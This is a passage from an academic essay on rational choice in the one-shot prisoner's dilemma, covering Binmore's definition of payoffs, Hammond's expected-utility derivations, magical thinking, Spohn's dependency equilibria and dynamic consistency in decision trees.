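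If payoffs are rankings of outcomes, they don't determine a choice without beliefs. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that the formal definition of such a game includes the players, their available moves, the outcomes and each player's ranking of those outcomes, but not the players' beliefs. He calls a choice rational if it is the best one given the agent's preferences and beliefs. By this standard, people who sold their homes in 2011 because they expected the world to end that May acted rationally, and anyone who disagrees has to criticize their belief. Similarly, if Row believes that Column will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, it is rational for her to cooperate, unless the belief itself is irrational.

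Lehtinen thinks that players in a one-shot dilemma should defect, but he describes this as a consequence of individual maximization, not as true by definition. In his calculation, though, the other player is equally likely to cooperate whichever act the first player chooses, and Ada rejects that premise.

### How Binmore could reply

The objections based on Lehtinen's example and on Darcy assume that a player's moves in the game define her payoffs. Binmore could say that he never meant this. In his first two steps, Row makes hypothetical decisions knowing Column's move, and Binmore uses these to deduce what she will do in the game. Lehtinen finds this reading more plausible and accepts it as an account of what payoffs are, but he replies that the hypothetical choices still differ from the one Row actually faces. If we may consult them, we could also ask whether she would choose mutual cooperation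 over mutual defection, and she would. She can't make any of these three choices in the game itself.

A better reply is that independence is part of what it means to play a game of this kind. Bonanno quotes William Harper, who regards causal independence as an idealization built into the table, and Robert Stalnaker, who says that one player's choices cannot influence the other's beliefs or actions. If they are right, Binmore can reasonably say that a player who expects her opponent's move to vary with hers has misunderstood the game.

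Ada can agree with both philosophers, however, since she doesn't think she influences anyone. Binmore needs a condition on her beliefs to count her as mistaken. Bonanno formulates one that requires Row to consider the same moves by Column possible whichever act she supposes she performs. As worded, it excludes a player who is certain that her opponent's move will match her own, but not Ada, who thinks her opponent might cooperate or defect in either case. A condition that excluded Ada would have to require Row to give each of Column's moves the same probability whichever act she supposes she performs.

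Binmore could build equal probabilities into the definition of a prisoner's dilemma, and then a player who respects stochastic dominance would defect. But twins who expect to match would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would still have to decide what to do. Binmore's view of rationality doesn't settle their choice, because he argues that a definition of rationality isn't supposed to determine how we interpret counterfactuals (Binmore 2015). Whoever models the twins' situation would therefore have to decide what would be true if Row acted differently.

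Binmore argues more convincingly for defection in his answer to his mother, where he says he should ignore what would happen if everyone copied him, because his behavior won't make them do so. He calls the opposite argument, that symmetry makes it rational to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, the "Symmetry Fallacy", and attributes it to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. If he rejects it because Row can't influence Column, his reason is the one a causal decision theorist would give, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines payoffs.

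### When fairness changes the game

Binmore has a stronger argument against people who say that Row might cooperate because she is kind or fair-minded. He distinguishes modeling a game from analyzing it. The modeler must put everything that motivates the players into the payoffs, and the analyst must then leave the payoffs unchanged. Binmore would include Sen's sympathy and commitment at the modeling stage. Lehtinen considers this requirement reasonable, and Hausman's overall rankings also include everything that matters to a player.

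For example, suppose that Row would feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator, and that the guilt is as bad for her as losing 3 points. Her payoffs are now:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 2 | 1 |

Row does better by cooperating with a cooperator, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If her probability that Column cooperates is the same whether she cooperates or defects, she should cooperate when that probability is above one half, and a causal decision theorist would agree.

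Guilt takes her out of the dilemma only if it lowers T by at least 2 points. Milder guilt that lowers T by 1 point, to 4, leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting still dominates. The match probability at which an evidential decision theorist cooperates falls from about 71% to 67%.

Row might instead care about how she acted, whatever Column does. Suppose having cooperated is worth an extra 2.5 points to her. If Column cooperates, she gets 5.5 from cooperating and 5 from defecting. If Column defects, she gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating now dominates.

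The guilty player and the player who values having cooperated are not in a prisoner's dilemma, so neither disagrees with Binmore about how to play one. Ada is in one, since her payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. One way to tell the three apart is to let them see the other player's move before they choose. The guilty player cooperates if she sees cooperation, the player who values having cooperated cooperates whatever she sees, and Ada defects either way.

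Redescribing outcomes after the fact can make any choice look consistent. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who violates transitivity by preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. But if "*x* when the alternative is *y*" and "*x* when the alternative is *z*" count as different outcomes, the violation disappears. John Broome, cited in the same chapter, proposes distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Applying this rule requires a view about which preferences are rational, which the axioms don't provide.

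Binmore is wary of explaining cooperation by adding concern for others to people's utilities. He says that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, but their behavior changes markedly with practice. A utility function fitted to beginners would therefore fail to predict their later choices. He suggests that beginners may be following a social norm that suits repeated encounters. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is just as psychological as a concern for others, so revealed preference theory gives no reason to favor the explanation based on norms.

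### What people do when they don't know

In the experiment that they published in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky in effect asked Binmore's two questions and then checked whether his conclusion followed. As Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, describe the design, people sometimes played an ordinary dilemma and sometimes learned the other player's move before making their own. Moreira and Wichert list the defection rates from this study and from Li and Taplin's repetition of it in seven games in 2002. The corresponding cooperation rates are:

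| | Other known to have defected | Other known to have cooperated | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Li and Taplin, average of seven games | 18% | 23% | 28% |

Ordinary concern for others can't explain Shafir and Tversky's results. Someone who returns kindness should cooperate most when she knows the other player has cooperated, but people cooperated more than twice as often when they didn't know what the other player had done. Daley and Sadowski conclude that the pattern is inconsistent with standard theories of such concern.

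The rates also allow a rough estimate of how many people departed from step 3. Suppose a player cares only about the final outcome, however she values it, and thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate whichever move she makes. If she would defect on learning either of the other player's possible moves, she also defects when she doesn't know the move. So anyone who cooperates without knowing the move would also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where she knows it. At most 3% + 16% = 19% of players would do so, but 37% cooperated without knowing. If the three rates describe the same population, at least 18% of players would have defected on learning either move but cooperated when they didn't know.

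Li and Taplin's results are much weaker. On average, 28% cooperated without knowing the other player's choice. This is below the corresponding limit of 18% + 23% = 41%, so the averages could occur even if everyone followed step 3. If we assume that anyone who would cooperate with a known defector would also cooperate with a known cooperator, the limit falls to the cooperation rate against known cooperators. The rate without knowledge exceeded this stricter limit in five of the seven games, by 3 to 14 percentage points. The reported rates are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 players in each condition. If so, the gaps amount to one to four people per game, and chance could account for much of the difference.

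If the effect is real, it has several possible explanations. Shafir and Tversky thought that people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, a related paper, suggests that someone may have one reason for an option if an event happens and a different reason if it doesn't, but no clear reason before she finds out. In the dilemma, a player who knows that the other has cooperated can defect to get the highest score, and one who knows that the other has defected can defect to avoid the lowest. A player who doesn't know what the other has done may be swayed more by the prospect of mutual cooperation than by either reason.

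Daley and Sadowski propose that people act as if they could influence the other player's move before he makes it, but not afterward. They cite Ellen Langer's work on the illusion of control, in which people bet more on a coin about to be flipped than on one already flipped but still hidden.

Evidential reasoning would produce the same pattern without any illusion of influence, because a player's move is evidence about the other's only until she learns what the other did. An experimenter could try to separate this explanation from Daley and Sadowski's by having the other player move first and hiding the move. People who thought they could influence only future moves would then defect, while evidential reasoners would still cooperate.

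Some players may also value trusting a stranger, which is possible only while they don't know what the stranger has done. Cooperating without knowing would then be a different outcome from cooperating with a known cooperator, and these players wouldn't violate the sure-thing principle. Under Broome's rule, they may distinguish the two outcomes if and only if it is rational to care about trust for its own sake.

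Even if we knew which explanation was right, we wouldn't know whether these players were rational. Daley and Sadowski assume that magical thinking is a mistake, but they note that in the games they study, someone who reasons evidentially would behave the same way. Data on how people choose can't show that one of these ways of reasoning is justified and the other isn't.

The results do count against Binmore's claim that a player who cooperates can't have been in a prisoner's dilemma. If the 18% estimate is right, these players preferred T to R and P to S in their informed choices, as his definition requires, and still cooperated. Binmore can call them inconsistent, but he can't also say their cooperation proves that the payoffs were misstated.

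## Applying expected utility to an opponent who also reasons

Binmore treats Column's move as a fact that Row might learn before choosing, much as she might learn tomorrow's weather. But Column is choosing too, and may be trying to predict her move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes this as the basic difference between decision theory and game theory. Decision theorists treat the results of a choice as moves of nature, while game theorists expect players to estimate each other's moves by working out each other's reasoning.

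### Why the usual theorems don't carry over

A theorist can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering her bets. If she is indifferent between getting a prize if it rains and having a known 60% chance of the same prize, she thinks rain is 60% likely. The method works because the bets she is offered don't affect the weather.

An opponent who reasons may act differently when the other player's options change. Suppose a theorist tries to measure how likely Row thinks Column is to cooperate by replacing her option of defecting with a safe payoff of 2. If she still cooperates, she must think he is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. But suppose Column would cooperate if he expected Row to, and defects only because he is afraid that she will defect. Now that she can't, he has less to fear, so he may cooperate. Her choice shows what she expects him to do in the altered game, which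 may not be what she expects in the original.

In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond credits this objection to Marco Mariotti and Pierpaolo Battigalli. In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?* (1995), Mariotti had already argued that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with elementary principles of game theory, and he blamed the framework of acts and states. In *Decisions in games* (1997), he doubts that Savage's axioms can justify assigning any probabilities to opponents' moves.

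We can't assume that Column always plays his dominant move when we derive Row's beliefs from the axioms, because whether a rational player does that in a one-shot dilemma is the question at issue. With that assumption, the objection may seem weak for the prisoner's dilemma, since Column would defect whatever options Row has.

### Hammond's copy

Hammond had already derived expected utility for a single person from conditions on how she chooses in decision trees. To extend the result to games, he adopts a device that Battigalli suggested. Applied to Row, his argument runs as follows:

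1. Describe the game by its outcomes, without utilities, since the argument is supposed to derive those.
2. Add a third player who is an exact copy of Row. The copy bets on Column's move, and nothing she does affects what Row or Column gets.
3. Let the copy bet first, in secret. The original game is still to be played, so Row and Column play it as they would have without her, whichever bets the theorist offers her.
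4. The theorist can therefore vary the copy's options without disturbing Column. The single-person theorem now applies to her, so she has a probability for each of his moves and maximizes expected utility.
5. One problem the theorist can give the copy has the same table as Row's. Since the outcomes are the same and the copy is just like Row, Row must choose as the copy does.

Suppose the copy's bets show that she thinks Column is 50% likely to cooperate. In step 5, she can take a gamble that pays 3 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects, or one that pays 5 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. The first is worth 1.5 and the second is worth 3. She therefore takes the second, and Row defects.

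Hammond's theorem gives every state a probability above zero, so Hammond has to decide which of Column's moves to include as states. He suggests including at least the "rationalizable" ones, which survive when we repeatedly delete strictly dominated moves. In the dilemma, only defecting survives. Deleting Column's option to cooperate assumes that a rational player never cooperates, so anyone using the argument to show that defection is rational should include both moves.

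### When the opponent is a twin

Step 4 assumes act-independent beliefs, meaning that within any one problem, each of Column's moves has the same probability whichever option the copy takes. Step 3 establishes only that Column's move doesn't depend on which problem the theorist gives the copy. Hammond treats each of Column's moves as a state of nature "determined entirely outside the tree", which is true in the sense that the copy can't influence it, but her choice might still be evidence about it.

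Suppose Column is Row's twin, so Row expects his move to match hers with probability 0.9. The copy is just like Row, so she resembles Column too. When she faces the same table, she may expect him to choose as she does. The first gamble is then worth 2.7 to her and the second 1.4, so she takes the first, and by step 5 Row cooperates. Step 5 still works here, but step 4 fails because the copy uses different probabilities for the two options.

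Hammond later described such a bet himself in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent already has the thousand dollars and can stake it on there being a million in the opaque box. The predictor put the million there only if he foresaw that she would bet. She gets whatever is in the box either way, so the possible payoffs are the same as in the original problem. Hammond finds the bet "quite tempting". Anyone tempted because the predictor would have foreseen the bet is using her own bet as evidence about its result, so we can't infer a single probability from her willingness to bet.

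The copy might instead think her choice is no evidence about Column's move, perhaps because she regards herself as a spectator. If she thinks Row is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she gives Column's cooperation a probability of 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Step 4 now works, and she takes the second gamble. But Row can reject step 5 because her own move is evidence about Column's and the copy's choice isn't, even though she and the copy agree about how likely each pair of moves is. If Row calculates as Ada did, cooperating is worth 2.7 to her and defecting 1.4.

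Causal decision theorists can accept both steps, because they require only that neither Row nor her copy can influence Column's move. For them, Hammond answers Mariotti and Battigalli well by showing how to measure beliefs about a reasoning opponent without changing what the opponent does. Evidential decision theorists have no reason to accept both steps when the players are twins, and Hammond's conditions on choice don't give them one.

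### A ranking for every belief

Another way to avoid the objection is to vary the player's beliefs while keeping her options fixed. *A derivation of expected utility maximization in the context of a game* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 2003) starts with an agent who ranks her acts separately for each probability distribution over the states. It gives conditions under which all these rankings order the acts by expected utility, calculated from a single table with a utility for each act in each state.

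If the states are Column's moves, Row's belief is a single number *q*, the probability that he cooperates, which is the same for both of her acts. She ranks the acts for each value of *q*. Suppose she would defect if she were sure he would cooperate, and also if she were sure he would defect. If her rankings fit a table of utilities, the expected utility of defecting minus that of cooperating is linear in *q*. This difference is positive at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, so it is positive at every value in between, and she defects whatever her belief.

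Ada can't state her belief in this form, because she needs two probabilities that Column will cooperate, 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. If asked how she ranks her acts when Column is 50% likely to cooperate, she would have to ask whether that probability is the same for both of her acts.

These rankings also leave out something that evidential reasoning needs. Consider a table of Row's payoffs that comes from subtracting 3 from both of her standard payoffs in the left column:

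| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 0 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 2 | 1 |

Defecting leads by 1 + *q*, as it does with the standard payoffs, so the ranking is the same for both tables at every *q*. But a player with these payoffs doesn't prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 90% chance of a match, cooperating is worth 0 to her and defecting 1.1. Ada, with the standard payoffs, would cooperate at the same chance of a match. We can't predict what Row would do as an evidential reasoner without knowing how she compares outcomes in different columns, and we can't infer that from her rankings of acts at each *q*.

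### Two kinds of consequentialism

Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework to games that may have several stages. A strategy specifies what a player will do at each point where she might have to move. She ranks her own strategies for every belief she might hold about her opponents' strategies.

Perea distinguishes two senses in which such a player can care only about consequences. Under utility-based consequentialism, a utility function on consequences governs her preferences. Under preference-based consequentialism, her ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of their consequences.

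Suppose that Column moves second and sees Row's move. His strategies are now the four response patterns from earlier. Row might assign probabilities of 0.1 to "always cooperates", 0.1 to "always defects" and 0.8 to "matches Row". Or she might assign 0.9 to "matches Row" and 0.1 to "does the opposite". Under either belief, cooperating gives her a 90% chance of R and a 10% chance of S, and defecting gives her a 10% chance of T and a 90% chance of P. A preference-based consequentialist must therefore make the same choice in both cases, which is to cooperate if the payoffs are the standard ones.

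The utility-based version implies the preference-based one but is sometimes stronger, because it requires the strengths of a player's preferences to add up. With the standard payoffs, Row prefers T to R by 2 points and R to P by 2, so she must prefer T to P by 4. Perea gives an example in which three players don't fully observe earlier moves, and one of them satisfies the preference-based version even though her preferences don't add up in this way.

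He proves that the two versions coincide if any of these conditions holds:

- the player has only two strategies,
- everyone observes all earlier moves, or
- there are only two players, and both remember what they knew and did.

The proof assumes that consequences are the sequences of moves actually made, that the player's preferences have an expected-utility representation, and that none of her strategies is weakly dominated. The last assumption excludes the ordinary dilemma, in which Row prefers to defect whatever she believes about her opponent. But the two versions still coincide there if Row's preferences have an expected-utility representation. Each pair of moves leads to a different outcome, so any assignment of numbers to pairs of moves is also a utility function on outcomes.

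In that dilemma, the preference-based version places no restriction on Row, because every combination of her move and her beliefs about Column gives different probabilities of the four outcomes. She could cooperate at every *q* and still satisfy it. She could also defect when she is sure of his move and cooperate when she isn't, as some of Shafir and Tversky's subjects seem to have done, although no table of utilities would then represent her preferences. So caring only about consequences doesn't commit her to defecting.

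Perea's framework can describe Column responding to Row's move if the rules let him see it. In the one-shot dilemma he can't see it, so he has only two strategies, and Row's belief about them is again a single probability *q* that is the same for both of her acts. A theorist who describes the game this way excludes Ada's belief before imposing any condition on preferences.

### Magical thinking with the standard payoffs

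Other theories allow a player's expectations about her opponent to vary with her own move. In Daley and Sadowski's model, a player *i* has a degree of magical thinking α*ᵢ* between 0 and 1. She expects her opponent to copy her move with probability α*ᵢ*, and otherwise to choose independently. If *P* is the probability that an opponent who chooses independently defects, her two moves are worth

*V*(cooperate) = α*ᵢr* + (1 − α*ᵢ*)[*P*(*p* − *y*) + (1 − *P*)*r*]

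*V*(defect) = α*ᵢp* + (1 − α*ᵢ*)[*Pp* + (1 − *P*)(*r* + *x*)].

Here *r* is the payoff from mutual cooperation and *p* the payoff from mutual defection. The gain from defecting is *x* against a cooperator and *y* against a defector.

In the standard table, *r* is 3, *p* is 1, *x* is 2 and *y* is 1. If *P* is 0.5, cooperating is worth 3α*ᵢ* + 1.5(1 − α*ᵢ*) and defecting is worth α*ᵢ* + 3(1 − α*ᵢ*). Cooperating is therefore better when α*ᵢ* is above 3/7, or about 43%. At exactly 3/7, the chance of a match is 3/7 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 5/7, which is the threshold for evidential decision theorists. Functional decision theorists also had a threshold of 3/7, because they assumed a perfect match with some probability and a coin toss otherwise.

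For other values of *P*, the threshold is (2 − *P*)/(4 − *P*). It falls from 1/2 if every independent opponent cooperates to 1/3 if they all defect, because Row gains less by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator.

Players in the model share a view about how degrees of magical thinking are distributed in the population, and *P* must equal the share of people whose degree is too low for them to cooperate. If all degrees are equally common, the cutoff α\* satisfies α\* = (2 − α\*)/(4 − α\*), which gives α\* ≈ 0.44, so about 44% of people defect and 56% cooperate.

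Daley and Sadowski's axioms concern how people choose between cooperating and defecting across many prisoner's dilemmas. The last four axioms assume that payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection is worth 0.

- Invariance: adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change a player's choice.
- Continuity: a player doesn't jump from strictly preferring one move to strictly preferring the other as *x* and *y* gradually change.
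- Monotonicity: if a player is willing to defect, she strictly prefers to defect once *x* or *y* increases and neither decreases.
- Convexity: if a player strictly prefers the same move in two games, she also prefers it in any game whose *x* and *y* are weighted averages of theirs.
- Interplayer sensitivity: if one player starts defecting at lower gains than another, her choice is more sensitive to *x*, relative to *y*, than the other's is.

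By the representation theorem, a group's choices satisfy these axioms if and only if the model fits those choices with a distribution of degrees of magical thinking that isn't too steep anywhere. A steep distribution could leave many similar players each willing to cooperate only if the others did. The choices also determine each player's degree.

A group whose members always defect satisfies all five axioms, with degrees of 0, and groups in which many people cooperate can satisfy them too. So these axioms, like the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, imply neither cooperation nor defection.

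### Whether magical thinking is a mistake

Daley and Sadowski treat magical thinking as an error, and in their model it would be an error even under evidential decision theory. Players regard each other's degrees of magical thinking as independent draws from the population, so a player who knew the distribution would learn nothing about her opponent from her own move.

In the population where 56% cooperate, for example, a player with a degree of 0.5 expects her opponent to cooperate with probability 0.78 if she does and 0.28 if she doesn't. She values cooperating at about 2.3 and defecting at about 2.1. In fact, her opponent is 56% likely to cooperate either way, so cooperating is worth about 1.7 and defecting about 3.2. A twin who expects her twin to make the same move doesn't make this mistake, because the twins' moves are correlated.

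Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment that helps separate magical thinkers from evidential reasoners. Morris and colleagues (1998) found that people cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second, even though the first player's move stayed hidden. Because it was hidden, evidential reasoners would cooperate equally often in both positions. The result therefore suggests that some subjects were thinking magically, but it doesn't show that everyone who cooperated was.

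### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks dependent beliefs can be rational. His *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) describes a kind of equilibrium designed to allow rational cooperation in the one-shot dilemma. The equilibrium assigns a probability to every pair of moves. Each player values a move by its expected payoff given that she makes it, and only moves with the highest value have positive probability.

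He compares it with two older ideas. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, an imagined mediator picks a pair of moves at random, using known probabilities, and privately tells each player her move. No player can gain by choosing a different one. The three kinds of equilibrium differ in the probabilities a player uses to evaluate a change of move.

| | Probabilities for Column if Row switches moves | Equilibria in the dilemma |
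|---|---|---|
| Nash | The same as before | Mutual defection |
| Correlated | Those given the move the mediator told her to make | Mutual defection |
| Dependency | Those given the move she switches to | Mutual defection, mutual cooperation and many mixtures |

In one of the mixtures for the standard payoffs, both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each player defects alone with probability 2/14. If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 5/7, so her expected payoff is 15/7, or about 2.1. If she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/7, so her expected payoff is 1 + 8/7, which is also 15/7. Neither move is better, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

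It isn't a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator told Row to cooperate, she would assign probability 5/7 to Column cooperating and use that probability to evaluate both of her moves. Defecting would then have an expected payoff of 1 + 20/7, or about 3.9, so she would defect despite the mediator's instruction.

Ada's probabilities don't form a dependency equilibrium if she is also equally likely to make either move. Cooperating is worth more to her than defecting, so in equilibrium her probability of defecting would have to be zero.

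When both players are certain to cooperate, the probabilities given defection are undefined, since the players never defect. Spohn therefore uses distributions that give every pair of moves a positive probability and lets them approach certain cooperation. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects then converges to one half or less, and the same holds with the players reversed. Defecting is then worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, no more than cooperating.

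In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that any outcome at least as good for every player as some dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium because every Nash equilibrium is, so mutual cooperation, which is better for both players, is one too. Cooperation is therefore rationally permissible, but it is required only if we add a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as rejecting any that is worse for everyone than another.

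Spohn objects to the quick argument that rational players in the same situation must act alike and should therefore cooperate. He points out that mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If both players defect, they act alike too.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) avoids this multiplicity by making the stronger assumption that players predict each other correctly in every possible world, so Row's opponent would have anticipated any other move she might have made. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than she can guarantee herself. In the dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the method first removes the outcomes where only one player cooperates. Cooperating now guarantees 3, so it then removes mutual defection, leaving only mutual cooperation. The method applies to perfect predictors but not to a player like Ada, who expects a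 match with probability 0.9.

### The causal objection to dependency equilibria

Spohn admits that dependency equilibria look like causal nonsense, because each player's move seems to depend on the other's. He answers that correlated moves may have a common cause. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, he keeps the players' actions causally independent but gives up the independence of their decisions. Spohn and colleagues give the example of two prisoners who have committed crimes together for years and may have formed beliefs that depend on each other long before the police separated them.

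Spohn and colleagues also consider the objection that choosing is like intervening from outside, which cuts an act off from its earlier causes, so the players' choices could have no common cause. They reply that a theory of rational choice must treat an agent's act as a result of her beliefs and desires, and that the players' beliefs and desires can have a shared history.

This reply shows that causally independent moves can be correlated. A causal decision theorist such as Lewis already grants that, and he still defects because he doesn't rank acts by their conditional expected utility. Spohn and colleagues say that ranking acts this way is the general rule when states depend on acts. The rule works for the student because her studying affects her result, but Row's move is only evidence about Column's. Someone who thinks that difference matters can accept Spohn and colleagues' account of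 common causes and reject the rule.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even causal theorists should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, once they use a model that includes the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) as a cause of her act. In his 2007 paper, he suggests treating the twins' decision situations as jointly caused and "entangled". Players may break this entanglement and defect, or keep it and cooperate.

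It is hard to see why a causal decision theorist would maintain the entanglement. If Row can break it without affecting Column, doing so gains her 2 points if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. If breaking it would change what he does, the players aren't causally isolated in the way the dilemma requires. Spohn could say that Row should evaluate the state of mind that leads to her move instead of the move itself, since that state shares a cause with Column's. But Spohn would then need an argument that rationality applies to the earlier state, and the idea of a dependency equilibrium doesn't provide one.

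### Rational folly

In a later paper, Hammond also takes dependent beliefs seriously, this time in a version of the dilemma with very many players, which Amartya Sen called the isolation paradox. Hammond borrows Shafir and Tversky's notion of quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice affected the outcome although they don't really believe it does. He calls this "rational folly" and shows it can sustain cooperation.

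Suppose each player meets a randomly chosen partner and receives the standard payoffs. A quasi-magical player expects a share γ*c* of the others to cooperate if she does and a smaller share γ*d* if she doesn't. Cooperating is better for her when 3γ*c* > 1 + 4γ*d*. If everyone thinks this way, everyone cooperates when γ*c* is close enough to 1 and γ*d* is close enough to 0.

If only some people think this way, the rest defect, so the share of cooperators can't exceed the share of quasi-magical thinkers. Quasi-magical thinkers have reason to cooperate only if their share is above one third, even if they expect nobody to cooperate when they defect. Suppose their share is 40%, and each expects 40% of the others to cooperate if she does and nobody to cooperate if she doesn't. She values cooperating at 1.2 and defecting at 1, so she cooperates. The other 60% defect and receive 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6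 on average, more than twice as much as the cooperators.

Hammond thinks such beliefs involve self-deception and should make economists uncomfortable. He suggests investigating whether evolution could keep them stable, which might make them more palatable. The figures above aren't encouraging, since cooperators who meet partners at random do worse than defectors. Cooperators would need to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

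The charge of self-deception doesn't follow from the definition of quasi-magical thinking, since quasi-magical players know that they have no influence. An evidential decision theorist could have the same expectations without deceiving herself if the people who think as she does nearly always choose as she does. In the example, such people would have to make up 40% of the population. If they don't, she is wrong about how similar other people are to her, though she is right about what her choice can cause.

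## Consequentialism in decision trees and choosing by plan

Perea's two kinds of consequentialism concern what a player values when she ranks her strategies. Economists also use the word for a condition on how she behaves as events unfold. Under this consequentialism in decision trees, her choice at any point depends only on the outcomes still reachable from there.

An agent can care only about outcomes and still violate this condition. Suppose she ranks complete plans by the chances they give her of various outcomes, picks the best plan, and carries it out even when another act would lead to something she likes better. Her ranking depended only on outcomes, but some of those outcomes are no longer possible by the time she acts.

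### Deriving the independence axiom from a tree

A decision tree shows choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. In the simplest tree that yields the independence axiom, a chance event comes first. With probability *a*, the agent reaches a point where she chooses between lotteries *L* and *M*. Otherwise she gets *N* and has nothing to decide. Her two plans are to choose *L* if she gets the chance, or to choose *M*. The derivation uses three conditions:

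1. Reduction of compound lotteries: the agent treats a two-stage lottery as the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. So the first plan amounts to *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N*, and the second to *aM* + (1 − *a*)*N*.
2. Dynamic consistency: she later carries out the plan she ranked best at the start. So at the decision point, she is willing to choose *L* exactly when *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≽ *aM* + (1 − *a*)*N*.
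3. Consequentialism in decision trees: at the decision point, *N* is no longer reachable, so she chooses as if someone had simply offered her *L* or *M*. She is therefore willing to choose *L* exactly when *L* ≽ *M*.

The last two conditions are about the same choice. Together they imply that *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *aL* + (1 − *a*)*N* ≽ *aM* + (1 − *a*)*N*, which is the independence axiom.

Hammond published an argument of this kind in 1988, and Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, gave a related derivation. Hammond split the assumptions slightly differently. He required an agent to choose at each point as she would if the rest of the tree had never existed, and he required the outcomes she chooses to depend on which outcomes are available and not on the shape of the tree. His trees exclude chance events of probability zero because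 if *a* were 0, both plans would lead to *N*. She would then be willing to follow either plan, and the same reasoning would make her indifferent between every *L* and every *M*.

The cautious agent who squares her chances violates the axiom, so she must also violate one of the three conditions. In an example with Allais's urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, red pays £1,000. If the ball isn't red, she can take £1,000 or a gamble that pays £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. Before the draw, she values the plan of taking the £1,000 at 1,000 and the plan of gambling at about 987. But if she learns that the ball isn't red, the gamble gives her a 95% chance of £1,200, which she values at 0.95² × 1,200 = 1,083.

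She violates dynamic consistency if she now gambles, and consequentialism if she takes the £1,000 because she planned to. She could avoid both violations by giving up reduction and valuing the gamble at 1,083 even before the draw, in which case she would have planned to gamble. Segal's *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (1997) shows that an agent can keep reduction and dynamic consistency without following expected utility, provided her preferences can vary from one point in the tree to another.

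Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilds the argument around regret. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond calls a family of preferences "prerational" if it can explain behavior in every finite decision tree as the avoidance of predictable regrets. He proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. If they also satisfy continuity and some further conditions, the agent maximizes expected utility and gives no event a probability of zero. Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026)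 summarizes Hammond's 1988 paper of the same name, and Hammond told Grilo that he regards the 2022 paper as an advance on the 1988 one.

### A game with one decision point

In the simultaneous one-shot dilemma, Row decides once. She has no earlier plan to keep or abandon, and as far as she knows, all the outcomes of the game are still reachable. Consequentialism in decision trees and dynamic consistency therefore don't restrict her move. Their requirements in other trees do restrict how she ranks lotteries, but Ada and Bea both rank lotteries in the required way.

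Hammond's framework can represent both Ada and Bea. In Ada's tree, Row moves first, and then a chance event determines Column's move: Column cooperates with probability 0.9 if Row cooperated and 0.1 if she defected. In Bea's tree, Column cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever Row does. Hammond's theorem applies to both trees, and an agent with the standard payoffs cooperates in Ada's and defects in Bea's. A causal decision theorist will object to Ada's tree, because it shows an influence on Column that Row doesn't have, but this is not an objection to her choice within that tree.

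If the decision tree put Column's move first and gave Row a separate decision after each of his possible moves, she would defect in both cases. But she would then know his move when she chooses, as in Binmore's two questions. In the simultaneous game, she can't tell which branch she is on.

### Foreseen reciprocation

The two conditions matter when Row can adopt a plan and another player responds to it. Suppose Column moves first, Row sees his move before making hers, and he can foresee how she will respond. If she would reciprocate cooperation, cooperating gets him 3. If she would defect, cooperating gets him 0, so he defects and gets 1.

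| How Row chooses | Her response if Column cooperates | Column's move | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a plan to reciprocate | Cooperate | Cooperates | 3 |
| Chooses afresh after seeing his move | Defect, since 5 is more than 3 | Defects | 1 |

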